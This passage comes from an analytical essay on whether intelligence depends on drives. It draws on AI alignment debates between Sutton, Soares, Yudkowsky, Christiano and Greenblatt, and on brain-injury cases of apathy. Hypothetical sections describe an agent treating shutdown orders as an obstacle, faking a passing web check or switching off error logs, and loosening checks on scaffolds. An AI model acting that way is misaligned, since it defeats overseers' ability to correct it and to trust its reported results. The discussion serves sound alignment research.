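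Byrnes also thinks that a machine could probably do without curiosity once it knew enough. By then, a system trying to invent a better solar cell would have learned that looking for new information helps, and could look for it as a means to that goal. His argument is therefore mostly about how a mind acquires ability, and is compatible with the mind later using that ability without the drives that helped to form it.

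Even learning does not always require a reward. A brain or a machine can improve its predictions by comparing them with what happens. Sutton agrees that an agent learns its model of the world mainly from the consequences it observes. Rewards matter more for learning what to do and what to think about, but they do not have to come from inside the learner. An animal in the wild has nobody to score its attempts, so its brain has to score them, but engineers can score a language model's attempts. The argument from learning thus supports the need for some signal that separates good attempts from bad ones, but that signal counts as a drive only if the system contains it and uses it without being told to.

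### Goals as part of the definition

Sutton defines intelligence in a way that would rule out an intelligent system without goals. He told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and adopted the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In Sutton's view, a system without goals merely behaves. When Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next word, Sutton replied that this does not count because accurate predictions do not change the world.

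Patel then pointed out that language models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and seemed to have the goal of solving its problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof and that such systems are "in some way given that goal". He distinguished mathematics, where the system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, from the physical world, where it has to learn them. He also called the reward function "arbitrary", saying it might be winning at chess for one agent and getting nuts for a squirrel. His definition therefore requires a system to have a goal, but the goal can come from outside the system.

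A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* similarly argues that the goals in McCarthy's definition could belong to somebody else, since an intelligent servant is conceivable. In a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton sets an even looser requirement. He considers whether a thermostat has a goal and, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, answers that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. By that test, a language model working through a proof has a goal, whatever is happening inside it.

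In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) also treat motivation as part of intelligence, alongside prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They reason that a purely predictive model provides no basis for ranking one state above another, which acting towards a goal requires. But they deny that this ranking must come from a living body. They see staying alive as one long and difficult goal, and argue that a sufficiently complex goal in a digital world could also require intelligence.

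Ma and Narayanan illustrate this with an imaginary language agent that must earn a certain amount of money on the internet by a deadline. A human partner sets the goal and carries out requests, such as getting past a website's test for bots, but contributes no ideas. The agent might sell code fixes, compare how much each kind of work earns and do more of whatever pays best. Ma and Narayanan say that even an uncaring algorithm that only does as instructed could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively, and they treat the ability to create new goals as a human trait that intelligence does not require. Although they claim that intelligence requires motivation, they would accept that a machine with no drives of its own could be intelligent.

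Whether Sutton calls a goalless predictor intelligent does not change what it can do. Even if he refuses, it may answer chemistry questions correctly, and someone else may use the answers to make a drug. Sutton also makes a claim that experiments could test. He says that a system needs a goal to tell better actions from worse ones, and that without one it cannot keep correcting itself as it works. An assigned goal could meet this requirement for learning, as long as the system could measure its progress.

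### An objective above the goals

When someone assigns a goal, we can ask where they got it. A researcher runs an assay to test a drug, tests the drug to treat a disease, and treats the disease for some further reason. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, think that such a chain must end in a single permanent objective. In their view, drives such as thirst come and go in service of that objective and produce temporary goals, such as walking to a particular well. Water matters because it lets the animal carry on, and the objective remains after the animal drinks.

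Their main example is the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep its future actions and situations as varied as possible. The value of a situation s is

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [H(actions at t) + α H(next situation at t)]

The sum runs over all future steps t. H is entropy, which is larger when there are more possibilities and they are closer to equally likely. E is an average over possible futures, γ discounts later steps, and α sets the weight of variety in situations relative to variety in actions. An agent following this rule avoids death, because a dead agent has no options left. It also heads straight for food when its energy is low, giving up some variety now for more later.

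Moreno-Bote and colleagues show the effect with a simulated four-legged ant. An ant rewarded for moving to the right ends up only running to the right, while one that maximises variety walks, jumps, turns and rotates. The researchers compare this with animals, citing experiments in which rats preferred exploring a maze to staying in a cage with free food, and monkeys gave up rewards for information that brought them none.

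The simulation explains how an agent could stay active with no task, but it does not show that the agent would be good at tasks. The ant varied its behaviour by jumping and turning, but it had no specified outcome to reach. The regress is also easier to solve for a machine, because its chain of goals can end with an instruction from a person, whose reason for giving it can lie outside the machine. The theory is more persuasive about animals, which have to decide what to do next without orders. A machine would face the same difficulty only if its owners wanted it to find its own projects.

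### What the dependence would mean for AI

People who think intelligence depends on drives disagree about where AI is heading, and some expect systems without drives to stall. Suri observes that AI is very capable with words and numbers but has not made robots effective in the physical world, and argues that machines will need motivation of their own to deal with complex, changing problems. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton praises language models as a scientific breakthrough but estimates that fluent language is about a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. He thinks the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so a capable agent must keep learning from its own experience.

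Others expect developers to add whatever is missing. Sutton is trying to do so at Oak Lab, which he founded with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. Byrnes shares much of Sutton's diagnosis. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he writes that current language models fall short of artificial general intelligence and have large gaps in long-term planning. But he suspects that the few drives a machine needs may be fairly easy to engineer, and he worries about which other drives companies will include. For example, a company might reward a machine for increasing a bank balance, which could work well until the machine became able to borrow money or break into the bank's website.

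The disagreement about safety is sharper. David Silver and Sutton predicted in 2025 that agents learning mostly from experience would reach superhuman ability. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agreed with the prediction but strongly rejected their view that they already knew, in outline, how to make such agents serve human welfare. Byrnes expects dangerous systems later because intelligence depends on drives, while people who expect a stall see that dependence as a reason to worry less about today's systems.

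Both forecasts assume that goals and scores supplied by people will eventually be inadequate. Javed defends this by asking who would produce new training data if every engineer at the big AI companies went on holiday. Those companies do rely on people for this. Sutskever told Patel he had heard that they all had teams producing new tasks for reinforcement learning. The arrangement could become too slow or expensive, but Javed's own example suggests a less drastic remedy than giving machines drives. He imagines a drone that learns from its own flights, instead of from data prepared by experts, to navigate by echoes as a bat does. The drone would need to keep learning and to measure how well it was flying, but in his example a person still decides that it should fly by echoes.

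## The case that wanting comes with ability

Suppose Javed's drone kept reaching its destination through fog, high winds and the loss of a rotor. It would want to get there in the behaviourist sense, even though a person had chosen the destination. Nate Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that any system good at long, difficult tasks will behave this way. If he is right, engineers who make AI better at such tasks will also make it want things, whether or not they mean to.

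In 2023, some people noticed that language models did not seem to want much, and asked when those who had predicted AI "agents" would change their minds. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that not wanting much and being bad at long tasks were more or less the same fact. He and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, also defines wanting by behaviour.

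### From long tasks to wanting

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to get its booking program running on a server by Monday. The server runs out of memory, then a software library turns out to be missing, and then the hosting firm takes the machine offline for repairs.

Soares starts by observing that a long task requires steering a complicated world into a narrow outcome. The server could be in countless conditions, and customers can make bookings in very few of them.

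The agent cannot foresee everything that will go wrong. If the job has ten stages and each could turn out in five ways, a plan for every combination would have nearly ten million branches. Soares made a similar point about biology in an earlier comment, which a participant quoted in the discussion beneath his post. A researcher who planned a whole programme of experiments in advance would have to decide what to conclude from every possible result, including results that would overturn the theory behind the programme. Running an experiment and then thinking about the result takes far less work. The agent similarly has to deal with most failures as they arise.

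After each failure, it also has to return to the same target. If it noticed an untidy database while looking for the missing library and started tidying that instead, it might be busy all weekend and have no bookings to show for it. This matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent gets past each obstacle and back on course with probability p, and the obstacles are independent. Its chance of getting past n of them is

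P(success) = pⁿ

With p at 0.95, the agent succeeds 77% of the time against five obstacles but only 0.6% of the time against a hundred. With p at 0.99, it succeeds against a hundred obstacles 37% of the time.

The last step is a matter of definition. An agent that gets the bookings working after three different failures wants them working in the same sense that Soares's imaginary blender wants apples. Soares concludes that AI succeeding at long tasks without more of this behaviour would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise. He admits that this seems almost tautological.

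The argument is close to a tautology, so it is hard to refute, but it supports fewer conclusions than the word "want" suggests. If the agent has overcome three failures, we can infer that it will probably try something else after a fourth, and that it may find solutions nobody mentioned. We cannot infer that it will care about the bookings once the job is over, or that it would have set up a booking service without being told to. A commenter raised a similar problem about chess programs, which do nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board. Either such a program wants to win, in which case we can predict little from wanting in this sense about behaviour away from the game, or a system can plan many moves ahead without wanting anything.

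Soares goes further and argues that a system skilled at removing obstacles will eventually treat people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle. This depends on what the target includes. An order to stop is an obstacle if the agent aims to have the program running on Monday whatever anybody says, but it ends the job if the agent aims to do what the company currently asks. Another commenter observed that people can also lose a want without trying to protect it. Someone may want to go outdoors every day while it does them good, and stop wanting to when it no longer does.

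Steven Byrnes reviewed Soares's post in December 2024, accepting the basic link and calling it useful to point out. Language models do not try hard to achieve long-term goals by themselves, which relieves people worried about AI but disappoints investors who want an AI that can found and run a company. If developers build what those investors want, people worried about AI will have more reason for concern. But Byrnes denied that this proves disaster is coming. An AI could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and integrity could win when the two conflict, as it does in some people. Designers might build the desire to finish projects so that it never makes betrayal look attractive, or people might keep long projects under human direction and use AI only for advice. He found the post vague about what it was arguing against and voted against including it in a collection of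 the year's best.

### Why training would reward tenacity

Soares's definition does not explain how a machine would come to behave this way. Yudkowsky and Soares offer an explanation in *The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement. They begin with a thermostat, which will run the heater indefinitely if its thermometer sticks at 67°F.

Some insects seem only slightly more flexible. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow, go inside to check the burrow, and come back out for the cricket. When he moved the cricket a few inches away while she was inside, she dragged it back to the entrance and checked the burrow again. Fabre reported that he could make her do this 40 times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped checking after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in.

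Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection tends to favour more flexible behaviour because it works against more kinds of obstacles. They compare a driver who has memorised a series of turns with one who has learned the street map and can plan routes she has never driven. Planning does not have to be very good to be useful. If flexibility brought no benefit until it reached the human level, they say, mice would have kept brains that were as small and used as little energy as a spider's.

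The same comparison applies to the server. If the machine has too little memory, a simple script that restarts the program after every crash will keep restarting it forever, much as the first wasp kept checking her burrow. An agent that notices the same error before each crash can look for the cause. If agents that change their approach after a failure get more programs running, reinforcement learning will make that behaviour more common, even if nobody rewards persistence itself. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the driven behaviour of OpenAI's model o1 in a computer security test. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack.

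Yudkowsky and Soares expect harder problems to require more of this drive, but they do not say exactly where it becomes necessary. An AI with better intuitions about drugs than any human might find a cure for Alzheimer's disease without much persistence. Curing ageing would more likely require a system that works out what it needs to know, runs its own experiments and keeps going when they fail. They acknowledge that some people give up easily, but doubt that any mind could match humanity's achievements in science and engineering without some tenacity.

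Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is a good reason to expect tenacity somewhere in any successful project, but the tenacity need not be in the AI. Under Bengio's proposal for a Scientist AI, for example, the people running the experiments would supply it. The argument is most convincing when developers hand a whole project to an AI and score only the result, because the AI then has to recover from failures on its own.

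### Wants that miss the target

Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that a system trained to achieve one thing may end up wanting another. His main evidence is human evolution, which favoured whatever led people to leave more descendants. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, people evolved a separate desire for hot meals, rather than a single overriding desire for descendants that made them cook purely as a means to having more. Such desires generally led to more descendants in the conditions in which humans evolved. People later invented birth control, which let them satisfy many of their desires while having fewer children.

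An agent's training could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose developers train it on thousands of broken servers, and an automatic check scores each attempt by requesting a web page and looking for the right reply. The agent might come to pursue working programs, successful checks or empty error logs. These nearly always occur together in training, so the developers could not tell from the scores which one it was pursuing. On the booking company's server, one could occur without the others. If the agent pursued successful checks, it might put up a page that gives the expected reply and leave the booking program broken. If it pursued empty logs, it might switch off the logging.

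Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI which mostly does what people want during training might not do so if it became more capable. Human evolution shows that selection can produce such a mismatch, but one example is not enough to tell how likely a mismatch is. The human mismatch was also partly visible before modern technology. The Kahun Papyrus, an Egyptian medical text from about 1850 BCE, contains recipes for contraceptives, so a careful observer could have seen that people were not just trying to have as many descendants as possible. Developers might similarly detect a mismatch in an AI by testing it in unusual conditions, if they think of the right ones, and unlike evolution, they can then change the training.

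In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler makes Zador and LeCun's point about natural selection more precise. An organism must maintain itself to pass on its genes, whereas machine learning selects parameters. An agent that repaired a server and then allowed itself to be deleted could score as high as one that tried to keep running, and developers could still adjust the weights based on the deleted agent's attempt. This weakens the case for expecting a survival instinct, but an agent could come to want empty logs without one.

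The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objects to describing AI in terms of wants. In Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), he writes that a computer only follows simple instructions. The results can be too complex to predict from the code, but he denies that this complexity is evidence of desire. He attributes goal-oriented behaviour to a system's training. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with most of this, since they define wanting by behaviour and think that training produces it. An agent that switches off the logs causes the same trouble however it learned to do so. Fortnow's objection is stronger against the later chapters of their book, which he says treat a superintelligent AI as acting in its own interest, because persistence at a task does not show that a system has interests of its own.

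### Answering without wanting

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training language models on human judgements, argued in the discussion beneath Soares's post that Soares had overstated the link. A system might be very good at saying which action would best achieve some outcome X without wanting X. One way to find out is to ask it the same question about a different outcome, Y. A model that can explain how to keep the booking program running can probably also explain how to take it offline. It uses the same knowledge of servers in both cases, and the question determines which outcome it plans for:

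best action = argmaxₐ E[G | a]

G is the outcome named in the question, a is a possible action, and E is the expected amount of G if somebody takes that action. The calculation doesn't favour any choice of G over another. If the system treats X and Y alike, it seems to want neither.

A defender of Soares replied that this shows only that a system can plan for X without wanting X, which Soares had never denied. The system might still want something else. A human adviser who answers both questions usually has some further reason for doing so, and an AI that could answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have goals too. But this comparison assumes much of what it is meant to prove, because people have wants before anybody asks them anything, and the two sides disagree about whether a question-answering machine needs any.

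Soares gave a better reply in his earlier comment about biology. He argued that an "oracle" that only answers questions could not produce a complete plan for a chaotic world, just as no chess program could list all its moves before the game. For a hard task, it might fail to find a plan, or it might recommend running a reasoning system on the spot. It might instead ask for continual observations and return one action at a time, with no explanation that people could follow. Soares thought that calling it an oracle in this last case would give people false comfort, because it would be directing events.

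Others in the discussion asked why repeating a question should change anything. The company could ask the model for the next step, carry it out, report the result and ask again. Fifty such questions might get the program running, and the model could answer a fifty-first about shutting it down just as well. Soares's reply shows that somebody or something has to keep track of the goal between questions, but not that it has to be the model.

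Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered how developers might train an agent for long projects without making it want the projects' long-term results. In a six-month project, a person could review each hour of the agent's work and rate how well it seemed to serve the final objective. The agent might then learn to take steps the reviewer would approve of, and care little about the final outcome. On the server job, a reviewer might give the agent full marks for asking permission before moving customer data to another machine, while an agent scored only on whether bookings worked by Monday would gain nothing by asking. Greenblatt accepted that the reviewed agent might perform worse, but thought it unclear how much worse.

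Christiano agreed that more powerful systems would be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. He thought a system that earns high reward in many different settings is likely to want reward itself, or something that regularly accompanied reward during training. He expected this tendency to increase with general competence and saw no special connection to the length of tasks. Each new language model therefore provides some evidence for or against his account, whereas Soares's defenders could dismiss a model that wanted little as not yet good enough at long tasks.

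### The model and the software around it

Developers usually turn a language model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and carries out its suggestions. For the booking program, the scaffold might send the latest error message to the model, ask what to do next, run the suggested command, and repeat until a check shows that bookings work. The knowledge of servers comes from the model, but the model stops after each answer, so the scaffold has to keep track of the target and call the model again. Together they want a working booking program in the behaviourist sense, although the model alone might not.

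Greenblatt thought this undermined Soares's claim about risk. In the agents of 2023, people had designed the part that kept returning to the goal, and they could read its instructions. The model, which nobody understood well, did not need a long-term goal. He compared such an agent to a company, which can pursue a plan for years without every employee caring about it. Another commenter objected that employees do want things, such as the approval of their managers, who in turn want approval from their own managers. The answer was that these wants may be short-term, which would probably make them less dangerous.

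Greenblatt added that the argument would be less reassuring if agents came to get most of their ability from reinforcement learning, because training would then have shaped the goal-directed behaviour inside the model. Even an engineered loop could become dangerous, since a company that wanted faster repairs might give it more permissions and fewer checks. The system could then cause harm even if no neural network in it had a goal of its own.

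Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that goals still count as wants when people assign them and can see them. He thought that language models with suitable training, prompts and scaffolds already wanted things to some degree in 2023, and that later systems would want them more. He found it confusing to define wants partly by people's inability to control them. He treated whether people could see and control an AI's wants as a separate question, which depended largely on whether the AI's written reasoning would remain an accurate record of how it made decisions. He and Soares both thought that people would be in a fairly good position if that record stayed accurate until AI reached human level and beyond.

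Christiano did not object to Kokotajlo's definition, but he thought it made Soares's conclusion much less alarming. If an AI wants X only in the sense that it finds ways to achieve X when told to, its owner can change what it wants by telling it something else. The usual arguments for AI risk depend on wants that people cannot control or test for. Christiano called it a "sleight of hand" to establish that an AI has the first sort of want and then warn that it will behave as if it had the second. If the agent succeeds at the server job, that shows it can pursue the company's goal through several failures. To learn whether it also has a goal that the company cannot change, the company would have to change the instruction and see what the agent did.

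### What each side predicted in 2023

Soares had given a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing as an example of a long task that AI could not yet do well. Building on this example, one critic gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with a random novel from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be people who did not know which book was which, or language models that agreed with human judges at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. If AI succeeded, the critic was 85% confident that a system about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Most of the apparent agency would come from a scaffold that prompted the model to plan, criticise its work and try again.

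That deadline has passed, but the 85% forecast is hard to score because the two sides never agreed on a test for being tool-like. A defender of Soares objected that this was almost the whole disagreement, and that researchers needed many more scientific insights before they could make such predictions precise. The critic suggested asking a random sample of AI researchers how much a system seemed to want things, and leaving the bet unsettled if their answers were unclear.

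In his post, Soares predicted that AI would behave more as if it wanted things as it got better at long tasks, but he gave no date or probability. Christiano asked for a task that AI could not do before it wanted things in this sense, and said he expected Soares to be writing the same kind of post even after AI had made research ten times faster. Another participant offered an answer that Soares had given elsewhere. Soares did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on data from before 1990, to invent certain later ideas about what goals to give a superintelligent machine, such as having it work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He considered this only a tangential test, and a model could fail it through lack of originality, whatever it wanted.

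Christiano and Kokotajlo also expected AI to behave more as if it wanted things, so an increase in such behaviour would not by itself show whether they or Soares were right. Changing an agent's instructions partway through a long project would be a more informative test. If the agent dropped its old target and pursued the new one equally well, that would support Christiano's view that a system can complete long tasks without lasting wants of its own. If capable agents regularly kept working towards something nobody had asked for, that would support Soares's second claim.

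## People who keep their intelligence and lose their drive

In 1981, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described a 25-year-old businessman who had become almost completely inactive after a wasp sting damaged his brain. He would lie awake on his bed for hours, asking no questions and taking no interest in anybody. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues, 2008) retells the case and adds that he could still play high-level bridge when prompted.

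Bridge takes memory, inference and planning, and every deal is different, so this man had kept considerable problem-solving ability after losing most of his drive. But he had learned the game before the sting, so his case shows only that an ability can survive the loss of drive.

### Auto-activation deficit

Laplane and his colleagues reported three such patients in 1984, all with toxic brain damage. Their intelligence was normal and they had little or no trouble moving, but they did almost nothing unless somebody stimulated them. Scans showed damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, mainly in the globus pallidus. Neurologists have given the syndrome several names, including psychic akinesia, athymhormia and auto-activation deficit.

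*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) gives one of the fullest descriptions, of a 60-year-old university professor whom Habib followed for more than seven years. The professor used to start work at three in the morning and was keen on gardening, reading and fine cooking. Then several tiny strokes damaged the caudate on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he ate on principle, without appetite, and taught some of his classes as a routine. In the consulting room, he would sit still and silent until the neurologist asked him something, and then answer appropriately but briefly. Asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he always said he had had no thoughts at all. He never seemed bored, anxious or sad.

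The inertia can be dangerous. A 19-year-old Corsican woman with the syndrome sat on a village bench from morning until after sunset because her parents had left her there to rest. On another occasion she stayed in place on a beach while the shade of her umbrella moved away, and was badly sunburnt. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who dived into his swimming pool, took a few strokes, then stopped and sank. He knew that he was drowning and that a few strong kicks would bring him to the surface, but he did not kick until he saw his daughter diving in to save him. Doctors later found two large tumours in his brain, one pressing on the basal ganglia. His case illustrates Hume's claim that knowing how to reach an outcome does not by itself move anyone to pursue it.

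The professor's intellect may not have been fully intact. His memory, concentration and general intellectual level were all good, but he did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test. In this test, the patient has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the examiner reveals only whether each choice was right. The professor had not found the first rule after 50 attempts. The examiner sets the goal, but patients must think up possible rules and try them out themselves, so his failure might reflect a lack of initiative. It might equally reflect a separate loss of reasoning, since the caudate is connected to parts of the frontal lobes that people use for this kind of task.

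Patients may also need encouragement throughout a test. According to Scientific American, they pass tests of intelligence and memory as long as the examiner keeps urging them to continue. In that case the examiner provides persistence as well as a goal, and the score measures what the patient can do with a helper. Habib adds that prompting sometimes fails.

### KD and the traffic lights

Adam and colleagues measured the effect of lost drive on performance much more precisely in KD, the stroke patient with a normal IQ and very little initiative. He had been outgoing, but his friends now found him boring. He loved music, but after moving flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". Yet he scored below the threshold for depression on several standard scales.

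In the main experiment, KD looked at a red light that turned amber and then green. At green he had to move his eyes to a target as quickly as possible, and the sooner he did so, the more money he won:

R = 150 × e^(−t/100)

R is the reward in pence and t is the time in milliseconds since the light turned green. People take about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement after a signal, so anyone who waited for green could win only about 20 pence. A player whose eyes began to move 63 milliseconds after green would win about 80 pence. To move that early, a player had to prepare while the light was amber, without knowing how long amber would last, and risk a 10 pence fine for moving too soon.

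Healthy volunteers took the gamble often, with an average of 42% of their responses early. Half of those early responses succeeded and half were fined. The volunteers also became bolder with practice, going from 31% early responses in the first hundred trials to 45% in the third hundred. Only 8% of KD's responses were early, and most of those earned a fine. His rate did not improve with practice, at 8% in his first hundred trials and 7% in his last. He won 14 pence per trial, while the volunteers averaged 18.

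The researchers then gave him a single dose of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and tested him again an hour later. His early responses rose from 14% in the first hundred trials to 43% in the last. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the rise, because the results of six volunteers who repeated the test without the drug barely changed. L-dopa had no significant effect on healthy people.

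A second experiment involved no fines. KD looked at targets that appeared on the left or right, and quick eye movements to one side earned money. Healthy volunteers were 13 milliseconds faster towards the paying side. KD was equally fast towards both sides before taking L-dopa, and 27 milliseconds faster towards the paying side after taking it. This makes it less likely that he had merely become afraid of fines in the traffic-light game.

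KD's IQ was normal before he took any dopamine drug, so the treatment cannot have worked by restoring his general intelligence. It seems to have made money influence his actions. His steady improvement during the session after L-dopa looks like learning, but he lost most of the gain after four weeks off the drug. If dopamine had only helped him learn the game, he should have kept the gain. Adam and colleagues think that dopamine probably also made him more willing to make the effort to act. He later took ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. His winnings then matched those of the best healthy volunteer, his apathy score fell into the normal range, and he found a job.

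The experiment also shows that an assigned goal was not always enough for KD. The researchers had told him to make as much money as possible, but he did not. On an IQ test, each question specifies fairly exactly what to do next. In the traffic-light game, KD had to find a profitable way to play and keep it up for hundreds of trials, with only the money to guide him. A person could therefore answer questions well but pursue an assigned goal badly, even in a session of under an hour.

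### Acting on instructions and acting for money

Schmidt and colleagues found a split similar to KD's in 13 patients with auto-activation deficit. Each patient squeezed a hand grip under two conditions. In one, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they could win various amounts of money, and their winnings depended on how hard they squeezed. The comparison group was 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication.

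Both groups adjusted their force to instructions equally well, but only the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder when more money was at stake. The patients with auto-activation deficit squeezed about as hard for small sums as for large ones, although their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, changed with the amount as much as the other group's did. Their bodies evidently reacted to the money, but the reaction did not affect their effort. In healthy people, the reaction affects effort even without awareness of the amount. *How the brain translates money into force* (2007) reports that they squeeze harder for larger rewards even when the experimenters flash the amounts too briefly for them to say what was on offer.

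Pay cannot explain why these patients followed instructions so accurately, because it had so little influence on how hard they squeezed. They may have had another motive, such as wanting to please the experimenter. Or people may have a way of responding to requests that depends very little on the expected reward. If so, work on request can need less drive than it appears to.

The findings are less clear about what the patients had lost. If skin conductance reflects how much someone values money, the patients still valued the larger sums but no longer put more effort into winning them. But sweating also increases with surprise or stress, so it is weak evidence that they wanted the larger sums. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes other people who can talk about their plans and goals, and often know what they want to do, but cannot get started.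 These people still have some drive in the broad sense, though they may appear to have none.

Squeezing a grip also requires almost no thought. The results show that people can follow simple instructions when rewards no longer energise them, but a patient might need more motivation to solve a long puzzle when told to.

### Drive and planning recover separately

A patient known as LD is the clearest case of drive returning without a matching return of ability. He was a 26-year-old kitchen assistant with eight years of schooling. After a heroin overdose, his circulation collapsed, and he spent 15 days in a coma. When he woke, he did not speak or start any activity unless somebody stimulated him, and he described his mind as completely empty. In *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, Riveros and colleagues report how he did over the next three years.

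They first assessed him four months after the overdose but could not finish, partly because he showed so little initiative. At 15 months, when his drive was still very low, he scored 99 (the average is 100) on Raven's matrices, a test in which people work out which piece completes a pattern. At 36 months he scored 92. Between those two tests, his ratings for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He now chose films to watch, went shopping regularly and said he was dreaming again, but he still depended on others to organise anything complicated.

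His scores on planning and flexible thinking remained poor. In one sorting test, he named two rules correctly at 15 months and three at 36 months, while healthy people name about 14. If his planning had been poor only because he lacked motivation, it should have improved a good deal as his drive returned. His score on Raven's matrices did not rise either. It fell from 99 to 92, a change small enough to be chance variation.

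Riveros and colleagues attribute LD's uneven recovery to the location of the damage. It was worst in the upper part of the basal ganglia, which belongs to circuits involved in planning and control. The lower part, which they associate with motivation, was less badly damaged and may have recovered. They cite a patient with damage to the upper part of the globus pallidus who had trouble with planning but kept his or her initiative, and another with damage to the lower part who lost initiative but had no trouble with planning. Habib describes a travelling salesman whose recovery was the reverse of LD's. After two small strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals from the basal ganglia to the cortex, his memory and abstract reasoning recovered within a year, but he remained as passive as before.

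Together, these cases come close to a double dissociation between initiative and planning, and make it more plausible that patients who lose both have separate damage to each. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient with strokes in both thalami and the right putamen who had lost initiative, had trouble planning and reported events that had never happened.

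LD's case is weaker evidence that intelligence survives the loss of drive. His scores on a verbal intelligence scale were only 79 and 84. Nobody knows what he would have scored before the overdose, and his limited schooling may have held him back. His memory was also poor, and the lack of oxygen had damaged other parts of his brain. Because the first assessment was incomplete, there is no Raven's matrices score from when his drive was lowest. Other cases could have the same gap, since the patients with the least drive are the hardest to test.

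### EVR's good answers and bad choices

Levy and Dubois (2006), in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, distinguish three problems that reduce purposeful behaviour. Some patients cannot start thoughts and actions, which Levy and Dubois consider the most severe form of apathy. Some have difficulty working out a plan of action, as LD did after his drive recovered. Others cannot connect their emotions with what they are doing or about to do. Levy and Dubois associate this last problem with damage to the lower and inner parts of the frontal lobes, the region that surgeons removed from a patient called EVR.

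EVR had been a responsible husband and employee until the age of 35, when he had an operation for a brain tumour. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that he then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised. He went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, his long marriage ended, and so did a hasty new relationship with a disreputable partner. He eventually had to move in with his parents. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who described him in 1985, found that he could spend hours comparing restaurants, discussing their menus and seating and even driving past to see how busy they were, without managing to choose one. But his scores on almost every standard test of intelligence, language, attention and planning were normal or better.

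Unlike KD, EVR started plenty of things, but he had difficulty choosing which ones were worth starting. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether he had forgotten how to think about personal and social problems. They asked him to suggest ways out of awkward situations, predict what would follow from each and describe the steps to a social goal. He did at least as well as healthy people. Damasio later recalled that EVR, after listing many options, remarked that he still would not know what to do.

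*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) attributed such cases to the loss of somatic markers, the feelings that normally narrow down a person's options. That loss would explain why someone might spend hours choosing a restaurant, and why someone who gives up reasoning chooses recklessly.

Much of the evidence for this explanation came from the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Healthy players gradually learn to avoid the bad decks, and their skin conductance rises just before they draw from a bad one. Patients with damage like EVR's keep choosing the bad decks and don't show this rise. Damasio's group took this to mean that bodily signals guide people to the better decks before they consciously know which ones are better.

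The main criticism is that players may know more than the researchers assumed. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players in more detail and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, asked players what they knew after every ten cards while recording their skin conductance. Most players had partial knowledge of the decks from around the 20th card. They went on to play well, but their skin conductance did not differ before good and bad choices at any stage. The later experiments in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* also failed to support Damasio's theory. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, had already pointed out that there was little evidence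 that bodily signals cause good decisions rather than accompany them.

Patients may also fail the gambling task because they have trouble abandoning a preference they have learned. The bad decks offer larger wins and look better at first, so players learn to prefer them and then have to switch. Schneider and Koenigs report that damage to this part of the brain makes it harder to adjust when the value of a choice changes. Damasio's supporters reply that many patients do very well on the Wisconsin card sorting test, where the rules also change, and that some patients can say which decks are bad but choose them anyway.

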